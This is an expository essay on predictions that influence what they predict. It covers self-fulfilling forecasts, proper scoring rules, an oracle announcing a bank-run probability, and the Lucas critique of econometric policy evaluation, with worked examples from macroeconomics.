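# Predicting passive and reactive systems, and the risks of forecasters that influence what they forecast

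## Passive systems, reactive systems and forecasters that affect what they forecast

An astronomer who publishes the time of the next solar eclipse has no effect on the eclipse, but an economist who publishes a forecast of a bank run may well affect the bank, because depositors who read the forecast may all withdraw their money at once. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), even a rumour that withdrawals will exceed what the bank can pay may fulfil itself. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit, and contrasted them with the invented story of the Last National Bank. The bank is sound on a Wednesday morning in 1932, but it is ruined within two days because enough depositors come to believe that it has already failed.

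A *passive system* is a process that is unaffected by predictions about it, such as the eclipse. A *reactive system*, such as the bank, is affected by predictions about it, usually because someone reads them and acts. Several fields have encountered reactive systems independently and given the problem different names. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues include the self-fulfilling prophecy in sociology, the Lucas critique in macroeconomics (the objection that statistical relationships fitted under one policy may fail under another) and, most recently, *performative prediction* in machine learning, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts.

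This problem is easy to miss because a predictor usually learns from records of events it did not influence. Even if the records are accurate and the predictor models them very well, once someone publishes its forecasts, the process it is forecasting is no longer quite the one it learned about.

### Grading a forecast

A *sequence predictor* takes a series of observations and gives probabilities for the next one. For instance, it might use sixty days of weather records to put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.8. To learn, it needs a score for each forecast, and two scores are common. *Squared loss* is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast of 0.8 has a squared loss of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. *Log loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast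 gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it doesn't.

Lower is better for both losses. They differ most on confident mistakes. Squared loss never exceeds 1, while log loss grows without limit as the probability given to what actually happens approaches zero. Developers train large language models on text by minimising log loss, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out.

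Both are *proper scoring rules*. Under a proper scoring rule a forecaster gets the best expected grade by reporting what it believes, provided that the report cannot affect the outcome. For squared loss the algebra is short. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability p and reports r, its expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (r − p)² is zero exactly when the report matches the belief. The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the event is. Someone who thinks rain has probability 0.7 therefore expects to lose 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.25 if they report 0.9.

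All of this assumes that p stays fixed as r varies. That is true for rain, but in a bank run p changes with r, so the forecaster can influence p(1 − p).

### The bank example

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that an oracle can be as simple as a sequence predictor. Oracles appeal to safety researchers because they might be very useful without pursuing any goals of their own.

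Suppose that an oracle announces the probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. Depositors read the announcement, some of them withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

g(q) = 0.15 + 0.25q.

The rule g, called the *reaction function*, takes the announced probability and returns the probability that holds after the announcement. Here, each increase of 10 percentage points in the announced probability raises the actual risk by 2.5 points. Announcing 0.6 produces a risk of 0.30, and announcing that a run is certain produces a risk of 0.40.

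If the oracle announces nothing, depositors behave as if they had heard zero, so the *no-announcement baseline* is 0.15. Because of this simplification, a soothing announcement of 0.05, which might be expected to calm people down, raises the risk slightly, to 0.1625. Silence and an announcement of zero need not have the same effect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the refusal to answer its own reaction and uses that as the baseline.

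The straight line is also a simplification. Oesterheld and colleagues use a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, but their reaction function is a curve. In the middle of the curve, a small change in the forecast produces a larger change in the true probability, which is arguably closer to how a panic works. The gentler straight line makes the arithmetic easier to check.

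The oracle could report several different numbers, and the set-up does not determine which one the people who consult it should want. The baseline, 0.15, is the correct probability if nobody hears from the oracle that month, but the risk rises to 0.1875 once depositors read that forecast. One could instead ask for a number that is still correct after the announcement. A regulator who mainly wants the bank to survive might prefer zero, which is false but keeps the risk as low as any announcement can. An oracle built to get the best possible grade might report yet another number.

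To define g properly, we also need to distinguish *observing* an event from *intervening* to bring it about. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, unless someone has pushed the needle down. Suppose the oracle can see the bank's loan book and tends to announce high numbers when loans are going bad. An outsider who sees it announce 0.8 learns something about the loans. If a clerk types 0.8 by mistake, depositors may react just as strongly, but the loans are no worse than before.

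The reaction function gives the probability of a run when the number is set to q from outside and the bank's finances are left unchanged, as in the clerk's case. Heitzig likewise treats the oracle's report as an intervention rather than as evidence about what caused it. Confusing the two readings would overstate the announcement's effect, because bad loans cause some of the runs that follow high numbers.

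### Who reads the forecast, and what they can do

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if releasing it makes the predicted event more likely, as with the bank run, and *self-defeating* if releasing it makes the event less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard example of a self-defeating forecast, in which a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

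These definitions follow *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011), which objected to an older test that required a forecast to flip the outcome outright. In its counterexample, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Smith is more than 99.9 percent likely to win. Suppose an analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, and this leads eighteen people who had not planned to vote to turn out for Jones. Jones now has the 99.9 percent chance. Because the result is still uncertain, the older test would not count the forecast as self-fulfilling, which seems absurd.

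Other authors add further conditions. Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) instead requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. In a bank run, one depositor withdraws, a second takes this as a sign of insolvency and withdraws as well, and when the bank fails they all conclude that it had been insolvent from the start. This describes real panics well, but Kopec's test is more useful here because it needs only the reaction function and the baseline.

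A self-fulfilling forecast can still be wrong. An oracle that announces 0.6 doubles the risk of a run, from 0.15 to 0.30, and the forecast is still twice too high. (Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" for a number that remains correct once announced. The term for that property here is *self-consistent*.)

Whether a system is passive or reactive depends partly on who sees the forecast and what they can do about it. If the oracle's forecast of a bank run is locked in a drawer, the bank is passive with respect to that oracle, as it is to an obscure blogger whom no depositor reads. If a national newspaper prints the forecast, the bank is reactive, and a high forecast makes a run more likely. If the forecast goes only to a central bank that can lend the bank money overnight, the bank is still reactive, but a high forecast brings help and makes a run less likely.

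*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) illustrates the same point with a thought experiment about one person. A machine predicts what Bob will do next with 99 percent accuracy, as long as he hasn't seen the prediction. But Bob is a rebel who does the opposite of whatever he is told he will probably do, so showing him the prediction turns him from a passive system into a reactive one.

Merton thought that this kind of influence was "peculiar to human affairs". Harel (2026) disagrees in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, treating reactivity as a relation between a theory, its predictions and a particular set of agents who can respond to them. The theory may even belong to physics. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer who reads the forecast then invents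 one that can. Merton's comet is therefore passive only as long as nobody can change its course. In a real case, many scientists decades ago expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off the endangered list.

Harel requires that someone believe the forecast and act on that belief. An older dispute was about this condition. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described a homing missile that hits its target because a computer predicts it will miss and it then receives new instructions. Roger Buck replied that the missile follows orders and has no beliefs. Under the definition used here, the missile is reactive whether or not it has beliefs, because its course depends on the prediction. This broader definition suits machine predictors better, because their outputs can have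 effects without anyone believing them.

### Three channels of influence

The most familiar way a forecast affects what it forecasts is that people read it and act differently, as in the examples of the bank, the traffic and the snow leopard. This influence may even be the forecaster's purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that estimate each student's chance of graduating so that staff can help those with low chances. If a student who was predicted to fail then graduates, the forecast has served its purpose. Heitzig similarly argues that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer, and that this influence is not in itself a problem to fix.

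A predictor can also affect what it predicts through its own later inputs, even if no one reads its predictions. A language model generates text by predicting probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one token from them, and adding it to the text it uses for the next prediction. A *simulator* runs in this way. The term refers to a model trained to predict data, seen as a rule that can be run forward to produce many kinds of characters and processes. The same language model can continue a bank manager's letter or a depositor's complaint, much as the same laws of physics govern how both a person and a rock change over time.

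The distinction between observing and intervening is important here too. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) discuss models that imitate agents who could see something the model cannot. For example, a model trained on the notes of doctors who had looked at a scan may write "prescribed antibiotics" without having seen a scan, then continue as if one had shown an infection. A prescription in a doctor's notes is evidence about the scan, but one in the model's own output is not, because the model had no scan to base it on.

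Such a loop can form through video as well as text. The essay *Predictors as Agents* considers a model that learns to predict the feed from a video camera in its surroundings, and argues that a system trained purely for prediction can end up behaving like an agent. For instance, if a screen in view of the camera displays the model's forecasts, each forecast helps determine the next frame.

The slowest channel is later training data. A deployed model changes what people do, and the next version learns from records of that behaviour. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses predicted default risk to decide on loans. Customers with a high predicted risk may have to pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default, so the original forecast turns out too low. Customers may also change their payment habits to look safer, and the old correlations stop holding. The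 bank can retrain its model on the new data, but the new model will cause another shift.

How much this matters for language models depends on how quickly their outputs return as training data. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said in AXRP's episode *32* (2024) that people post model outputs online and act on them, but he described the loop back into learning as "not really closed, or at least not really fast". To keep this loop from closing, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* to train on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of released predictions never determine how the predictor is updated.

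Data that a forecast helped to create are also hard to use as evidence. Merton remarked that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. But Kopec shows that if announcing an economist's prediction of a bank's collapse is enough to guarantee the collapse, the collapse is no evidence for the economist's theory, because the bank would have failed after the announcement whether the theory was true or false. If the announcement only changes the odds, the outcome may be weaker evidence for the theory than it would otherwise be, stronger evidence, or even evidence against it, depending on who responded and how.

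If a model gives a student a 30 percent chance of graduating, the school may provide a tutor, and the student may then graduate. Unless someone records the tutoring, a model retrained on such cases would learn that students like this one usually graduate, and would stop flagging them for help.

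## The Lucas critique of policy evaluation

Macroeconomists faced the school's problem on a larger scale in the 1960s and 1970s. They had fitted systems of equations to decades of data on income, prices and employment, and were using them to advise governments on taxes and inflation. The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could forecast the next few quarters well and still give no useful information about the effects of a new policy. This objection became known as the Lucas critique.

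In Lucas's argument, a government consults the model and changes its policy, and people then adjust to the new policy. If the government acts on the model's predictions, the economy is a reactive system even if nobody else reads them, because the predictions affect people through the policy.

### The argument

Users of the models shared a framework that Lucas wrote as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, such as output and prices. xₜ stands for outside forces, including policies such as tax rates, and εₜ is a random shock. F is the form of the equations, and θ is a list of parameters that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they write down a future path for x, run the equations forward, and compare the result with that of another path. The comparison makes sense only if θ is the same for both paths.

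Lucas doubted that θ would stay the same when the policy x changed. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. How much a household saves depends on the income and taxes it expects, and whether a firm buys a machine depends partly on the tax rules it expects next year. The estimated θ therefore depends on people's forecasts of policy. An economist who changes x and keeps θ fixed assumes that people will keep forecasting the old policy after a new one has replaced it.

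Lucas proposed treating policy as a rule with parameters of its own, λ:

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ),

where ηₜ is another random disturbance. Changing λ changes the path of x, which the standard method takes into account. It also changes θ, which the standard method leaves out.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy, because θ(λ) stays constant as long as λ does. Even if θ drifts, forecasters can keep up by refitting, and Lucas observed that they did. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures going back to 1929 were available. If an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods in a row, they lowered its intercept by the average error. These habits improve the next forecast, but they would make little sense if θ were fixed, since older data would then make the estimates more precise.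 Lucas compared the practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a random step every period. In such a model, short-term errors can be small while the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects is infinite.

### A worked example

Suppose that a government pays firms a monthly subsidy x, and that firms set their spending on equipment, y, equal to the subsidy they expect next month:

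y = E[next x].

Under the current policy, the subsidy follows an *autoregression*, meaning that each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock. The shocks average zero, so firms expect the next value to be 0.9x. An economist who regresses y on x finds that y = 0.9x fits perfectly.

The government then lowers the coefficient to 0.2, so that subsidies fade quickly, and explains the change to everyone. When x is 10, the old equation gives 9, but firms now expect a subsidy of 2 and spend 2. They still follow the same decision rule, which is to spend whatever they expect to receive next month.

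More data from the old regime would not have helped. A second economist might think that firms spend nine tenths of the current subsidy out of habit. This habit theory fits every month of the old data as well as the forecasting theory does, and their predictions differ only once the coefficient changes. No statistical test on the old data can therefore tell the two theories apart, nor could a machine predictor trained on the same data.

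Someone who knows the firms' decision rule and the new coefficient can work out y = 0.2x before any new data arrive. Lucas called forecasts that can be corrected this way "correctibly incorrect". But the correction works only if firms know about the change. If the government makes it quietly, firms will keep spending 0.9x, and the old equation will stay accurate, until they notice. Lucas thought the response to unannounced changes would usually be impossible to predict from past data.

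### Household spending and tax credits

Household spending is the simplest of Lucas's examples. Milton Friedman had proposed that people consume a fixed share of their *permanent income*, roughly the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect. If past changes in income were partly lasting and partly temporary, the best estimate of permanent income gives some weight to each past year's income, and a regression of consumption on past income recovers those weights.

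Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. People who believe the announcement immediately raise their spending by the full long-run amount. The fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might not last, so it predicts a gradual increase in spending. As an illustration, assume that people consume 90 percent of permanent income and value a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and that the equation's weights on past income fall by 40 percent with each year further back. Consumption then rises by $900 immediately, while the equation predicts a rise of $387 in the first year and $592 in the second. The gap eventually closes in this case, but Lucas showed that it need not close if the supplement keeps growing.

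The tax-credit example gives a better idea of how large the errors could be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects firms' purchases of equipment, treating each tax change as permanent. But governments often use investment credits to fight recessions, and they make these credits temporary so that firms will buy equipment sooner, while it is cheaper. Firms that expect a credit next year also have a reason to wait, which lowers investment while the credit is off and makes the jump larger when it comes on.

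Lucas modelled a credit that switches on with probability q each year and, once on, stays on with probability p. The effect of switching it on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. Lucas took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. A credit that almost never appears but then lasts for ever (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29, which is the case that Hall and Jorgenson implicitly assumed. A credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much.

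### The Phillips curve

Lucas's main target was the *Phillips curve*, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The major econometric models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had denied this, arguing that a lasting change in inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. Economists tested their claim by running simulations on the models, and the results consistently contradicted it. Lucas replied with a small theoretical economy in which Friedman and Phelps are right but the standard test still indicates that they are wrong.

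The economy, which Lucas described in terms of output rather than unemployment, has many separate markets. A supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. It wants to produce more if its own price has risen relative to others, but not if all prices have risen together. When it sees an unexpectedly high price, it has to guess how much of the surprise is local. Its best guess is the fraction

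w = τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If b measures how strongly suppliers respond to a relative price rise, averaging over all the markets gives

output gap = w · b · (inflation − expected inflation),

where the output gap is the difference between actual and normal output, in percent.

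Suppose that b = 1 and w = 0.5, and that inflation has varied randomly around 2 percent for years, so everyone expects 2 percent. Output is 1 percent above normal in years with 4 percent inflation and 1 percent below normal in years with zero inflation. An economist who plots the data finds a stable line, output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1, and adding earlier years' inflation doesn't improve the fit. According to this line, raising average inflation to 6 percent would keep output 2 percent above normal permanently. But once suppliers expect 6 percent, that rate no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal.

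The slope can change as well. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, suppliers learn that a high price in their own market probably reflects high prices everywhere. If σ² starts out equal to τ² and then triples, w falls from a half to a quarter, and even unexpected inflation has only half its former effect on output.

The flaw in the standard test shows up when inflation is persistent. Suppose each year's inflation is ρ times the previous year's, plus a constant and a shock. Expected inflation then depends on last year's inflation, and a regression finds a coefficient of wb on this year's inflation and −wbρ on last year's. Economists added these coefficients to calculate the long-run trade-off, which gives wb(1 − ρ). With wb = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 the sum is 0.1, so each extra point of permanent inflation appears to raise output permanently by 0.1 percent, when the true effect is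 zero. The test fails because ρ describes how inflation behaves under a particular policy, just as 0.9 described the subsidy, yet it is part of a coefficient that seems to describe suppliers.

In this economy, b is a candidate for *policy-invariant structure*, the parts of a model that economists assume will stay the same when policy changes. It depends on factors such as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more this year and less next year. Lucas expected b to be fairly stable, and saw no reason for τ² to vary systematically with policy either.

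### Autonomy and structure before Lucas

Lucas acknowledged that others had anticipated most of the critique. One of the earliest was the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, in a memorandum for a 1938 conference on Jan Tinbergen's statistical work for the League of Nations. Frisch was interested in what was *autonomous* in an economy. A speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a later conference volume, described an autonomous feature as one, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

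Frisch's former assistant Trygve Haavelmo, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), defined a relationship's degree of autonomy by the size of the class of possible economies in which it would hold. He illustrated the idea with a car. By driving on a flat, dry road, someone could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, and that might be all they need to drive at a chosen speed. But the relationship does not explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as some working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would hold for the altered car too, so they have much more autonomy. A relationship with very little autonomy can still last a long time, as long as the conditions it depends on do not change.

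Haavelmo also gave an example about economic policy, in which banks raise the interest rate while they are lending more than savers deposit and lower it while they are lending less. In his model, a higher rate lowers prices, because it encourages saving and discourages borrowing. But excess lending pushes prices up, so interest rates and prices rise together, and someone looking at the data might conclude that higher rates cause higher prices. As with the barometer, a rise in the rate is evidence of excess lending only if the banks raised it under their usual rule rather than for some other reason.

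The correlation breaks down here even if savers and borrowers behave exactly as before. Haavelmo assumed that the equations for saving and borrowing would hold for any path of interest rates, but stressed that economists would have to justify such an assumption. Lucas gave a general reason to doubt such assumptions. Savers and borrowers care about future rates, so a new rule for setting rates may change how they respond to today's rate.

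Jacob Marschak (1953) considered how to forecast the effects of a policy that no one has tried. Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that an economist can look up what happened last time if the policy is old, but needs to know more if it is new. Marschak's example was a sales tax. Suppose buyers want 100 − 2P units at price P and sellers offer 2P units. Without a tax, the price is 25 and 50 units are sold. With a 50 percent tax, buyers pay 1.5P when sellers receive P, so the market settles where 100 − 3P = 2P. Sellers receive 20, buyers pay 30, and sales fall to 40 units. An economist who has estimated the supply and demand curves from untaxed sales can calculate these effects in advance.

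This works because buyers treat a tax like any other price increase, and prices have varied in the past. Heckman points out that knowing the old curves would not be enough if a government introduced random taxes where there had been no uncertainty about taxes. In his account, Lucas extended Marschak's analysis to people who plan under uncertainty and whose expectations depend on the policy.

Leonid Hurwicz (1962) made explicit that whether a relationship is structural depends on the changes someone has in mind. As Heckman (2010) summarizes the idea in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, a relationship is structural if it is invariant to a class of policy interventions, and it can then support valid forecasts for policies in that class. By this definition, even y = 0.9x is structural for a policy that makes the monthly shocks larger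 but leaves the coefficient at 0.9. The deeper rule, y = E[next x], also holds when the coefficient changes, but it might not hold under a law that caps what firms can spend on equipment.

This helps with a disagreement in the *Study week* conference proceedings. Haavelmo suggested that the value of a parameter may carry over to a new economic regime while the expected value of y for a given x changes. Another speaker was puzzled by this and asked what the right-hand side of an equation like y = βx could give if not the expected value of y for a given x. The objection seems correct for that equation. In the subsidy example, though, the firms' rule carries over, and that rule is a different equation from the fitted one.

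### Goodhart's law

*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, describes the critique as a warning that policymakers can't rely on an estimated relationship to persist once they adopt a policy meant to exploit it. This is very close to Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Both ideas apply to the Phillips curve, a regularity that people's expectations would undo if governments tried to exploit it.

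The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law can each apply without the other. In the subsidy example, the government may have lowered the coefficient to save money, without knowing about the equation y = 0.9x. The equation still fails, because firms forecast the subsidy. If Haavelmo's banks relied on the old correlation and raised interest rates to raise prices, the attempt would fail even if no one's expectations about policy had changed. Goodhart's law covers that failure, but Lucas's mechanism is not involved. Lucas's argument is also more specific than Goodhart's law, because it identifies what changes the parameters, which sometimes allows an economist to calculate their new values.

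### How far the parameters move

Lucas thought that such calculations were feasible for stable rules that the public understands, and probably hopeless for arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Economists soon tried to follow this advice. For instance, *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposed a way to keep an existing model but let its expectations respond to the policy under study. It applied the method to two models of the American economy, the St. Louis Federal Reserve model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model.

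Lucas summed up the critique as a syllogism. People's best decisions depend on the processes they are trying to forecast, and econometric models consist of those decisions, so "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". This shows why fitted parameters can shift, but not that the shift is large. If the government had lowered the subsidy coefficient from 0.9 to 0.88, the old equation would still give 9 when x is 10, while the true value would be 8.8, a difference many users of the model would never notice.

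Even the factor of 4.5 for the tax credit is calculated from assumed probabilities, and the calculation assumes that firms know them and adjust their equipment fully within a year. Lucas conceded that slower adjustment would probably make the factor somewhat smaller. Drift in a model's parameters also doesn't prove that people were responding to policy. Heckman notes that a model that leaves out expectations will look unstable whenever the pattern of outside forces changes, whether because of policy or something like the supply shocks of the 1970s. He judges the evidence that policy shifts moved the fitted parameters to be "at best mixed". A government planning a reform therefore can't tell from Lucas's argument alone whether its old equations will be off by 2 percent or by a factor of four.

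## The dispute over what stays the same when policy changes

After economists accepted Lucas's argument, central banks still had to set interest rates, and they still needed advice on what their decisions would probably do. Economists disagreed about how much of an economy a model must get right to be useful for this advice. Some wanted to start from people's preferences and the available technology and derive everything else. Others thought that most policy decisions are too ordinary to change the fitted equations. A more recent approach is to measure only the responses needed to compare policies.

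### Preferences and technology

Many of the models that followed Lucas are *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead despite random shocks, and prices adjust until their plans are compatible. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) relates the usual history, which begins with a 1982 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Economists hoped these models would separate the lasting features of an economy, such as tastes, technologies and institutions, from policy and short-term fluctuations.

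Such a model is appealing mainly because it can predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried, just as the firms' decision rule gave the right answer in the subsidy example. The equation fitted in that example, y = 0.9x, is a *reduced-form relationship*, meaning a statistical relationship that may hold only under the policy in force when the data were generated.

But a parameter that a model labels "technology" may still change with policy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, give the example of the parameter for how strongly output depends on capital, which most DSGE models hold constant. If wages rise relative to the price of machines, firms have a reason to develop production methods that need fewer workers, and the parameter may change.

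They fitted a model of the American economy to 184 quarters of data, letting one parameter at a time drift to see how much such parameters move. Like many others, their model uses a device introduced by the economist Guillermo Calvo. Each quarter, a firm has a fixed probability of being able to reconsider its price, and otherwise it only adjusts the price for part of past inflation. The estimated time between reconsiderations shortened as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and lengthened again once inflation came down. This makes sense, since an outdated price costs a firm more when other prices are rising quickly. But it means that the supposedly fixed probability reflects firms' decisions, and may well depend on monetary policy.

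Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, objected to the one-at-a-time method. Suppose the Federal Reserve starts fighting inflation harder, so that bursts of inflation die out sooner. If the model holds the Fed's behaviour fixed and lets only the firms' behaviour drift, the estimates will show a change in the firms' behaviour instead of the Fed's. Cogley and Argia Sbordone had instead let the trend in inflation drift and kept the pricing parameters constant. The resulting inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of an unrestricted statistical model. The constant parameters also implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices.

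This objection seems right, but it leaves open whether Calvo's probability depends on policy, and it isn't a general defense of DSGE models. Cogley points out that theory guarantees invariance only for a correctly specified model. When economists refit a misspecified model after a change of policy, any parameter can change to improve the fit, including those that supposedly describe tastes.

Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, measured how badly this can fail in an artificial economy whose true structure they knew. Its households differ in wealth and productivity, can only partly insure themselves against lost earnings, and either work a fixed number of hours or don't work at all. They generated data from this economy and fitted a standard model with a single representative household. The fit was excellent. A formal comparison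 favoured this model over a flexible statistical one by about ten billion to one, so a user would have seen no sign in the data that it was wrong.

One of the parameters, the labour supply elasticity, describes how strongly work responds to wages. Every household in the artificial economy had an elasticity of 0.4, but the estimate for the representative household was above 2 because it mostly reflected how many people were nearly indifferent between working and staying at home. A cut in the labour tax raised employment from 60 to about 64 percent, which left fewer such people, so the estimated elasticity fell.

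Chang and colleagues then used the fitted model to predict the effects of new policies. When the government raised transfers from 36 to 50 percent of its revenue, hours worked fell by 5.25 percent. The model had predicted a fall of between 3.04 and 3.22 percent, with 90 percent probability. It also wrongly ranked the labour tax cut as best for welfare, when the increase in transfers was better. But a rise in the capital tax hardly changed the parameters, and the model predicted its effects more accurately than those of the other single changes.

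Parameters can also move a lot without leading to bad decisions. In Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, a central bank relies on a model with the wrong Phillips curve. The model's parameters are not strictly invariant, but it remains a useful guide to policy. Yagihashi (2011), in a separate paper with the same main title, considered a model that misrepresents credit. A change in the inflation target moved its parameters substantially, but the additional loss of welfare was small. Whether a model whose parameters shift can be trusted therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

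### Ordinary decisions and changes of regime

Christopher Sims doubted that anyone had found the deep structure. In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, Sims (1980) argued that most of the assumptions economists used to tell apart the equations of their large models were not credible. He popularized an alternative, the *vector autoregression* (VAR), which predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables and imposes very little theory.

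A VAR looks like the sort of model that Lucas had warned about. Sims defended VARs in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982) by arguing that permanent changes in policy rules are rare. Most of the time, a committee is deciding whether to raise the interest rate a little this month, and the public has seen many such decisions before. In the subsidy example, the government would be choosing the size of one month's shock while leaving the coefficient at 0.9, so firms would respond as the fitted equation predicts.

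Sims thought people rarely believe governments that announce new rules. Brainard and Perry (1982), in their *Editors' Summary* of the journal issue, list his reasons. Policy in a democracy comes out of a struggle between many people, so even a determined official can't promise what it will be. A government may also benefit from announcing a rule and then find it harmful to carry out, which the public can foresee. And sensible policymakers change their behaviour slowly as evidence comes in, so it would be odd for everyone else to change overnight. Sims concluded that fitted relationships would shift gradually, much as they do when technology or institutions change, and called the critique a "cautionary footnote" to econometric policy analysis.

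The large models were still flawed because they treated policy as something set from outside, which led to the same confusion of cause and effect as in Haavelmo's example of banks and interest rates. Sims also showed that purely statistical tests of which variable moves first cannot settle the matter. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, Sims concluded that they are, but only with some assumptions about which movements in policy are independent of everything else.

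Sims may have underestimated how often people learn a rule. The same summary describes John Taylor's study of the Swedish investment funds system, which let firms set aside part of their profits untaxed and invest the money when the government released it in a recession. The rule was public and operated for more than fifteen years. A release lowered the net price of a typical building project by 16 to 30 percent, depending on the discount rate. While the system lasted, investment in buildings hardly followed the business cycle. It followed the cycle much more closely in the late 1970s, after the government had turned the scheme into a permanent stimulus. An equation fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted this change. However, Taylor did not credit the system with all of Sweden's earlier stability.

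Thomas Sargent raised a more awkward problem in *Autoregressions, expectations, and advice* (1984). If a model explains past policy as the sensible choices of officials pursuing their goals, it also predicts what those officials will do next. An adviser who uses the model to recommend a different policy contradicts it. If the adviser instead assumes that officials behaved arbitrarily until now and will start to optimise tomorrow, it is hard to see why the public never considered that this might happen.

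Sargent (2008), in *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, recalled that Lucas responded to the 1984 article by writing, "With friends like you, Chris [Sims] doesn't need enemies." But the objection also counts against Lucas's own examples, in which a government permanently changes its rule, which the public had thought impossible. In a Nobel lecture, Sims traced the difficulty to Haavelmo's generation, which had not worked out how a policy decision could be both a random event in the model and a person's choice.

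A partial answer is that officials and the public see the same decision differently. An official knows why the committee raised the rate this month. The public doesn't, so it sees the decision as a draw from a familiar distribution. This answer works if the committee follows a new adviser only occasionally. If it follows the same one every month, its decisions will start to form a pattern, and people will eventually notice.

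### Modest interventions

In *Modest policy interventions* (2003), Eric Leeper and Tao Zha worked out how far a policymaker can shift policy before people notice. In their model economy, the central bank switches at random between two regimes, with average money growth of about 3 percent a year in one and 13 percent in the other. People know that both regimes exist but cannot see which is in force, so they infer it from money growth using Bayes' rule. The central bank's adviser has only a linear model of the low-growth regime.

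An intervention is a planned series of monthly policy shocks e₁, …, e_K, measured in standard deviations. It has a *direct effect*, which is what happens if people go on believing in the current regime, and an *expectations-formation effect*, which comes from their changing their minds. The adviser's model captures only the direct effect. If C_s is the response of output s months after a shock of one standard deviation, the direct effect after K months is

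C₀e_K + C₁e_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}e₁.

In ordinary times the shocks are random and independent, so this sum has a standard deviation of √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C²_{K−1}). Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect by this standard deviation. The ratio measures how unusual the intervention's effects would be under the current regime, and an intervention is *modest* if the ratio stays well below 2 in absolute value.

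Persistence matters a great deal. Suppose for simplicity that every shock has the same permanent effect, so all the C's are equal. A shock of two thirds of a standard deviation is unremarkable in any one month, but 48 in a row in the same direction give (2/3 × 48)/√48, or about 4.6. Random shocks would almost never add up to that, because they would partly cancel.

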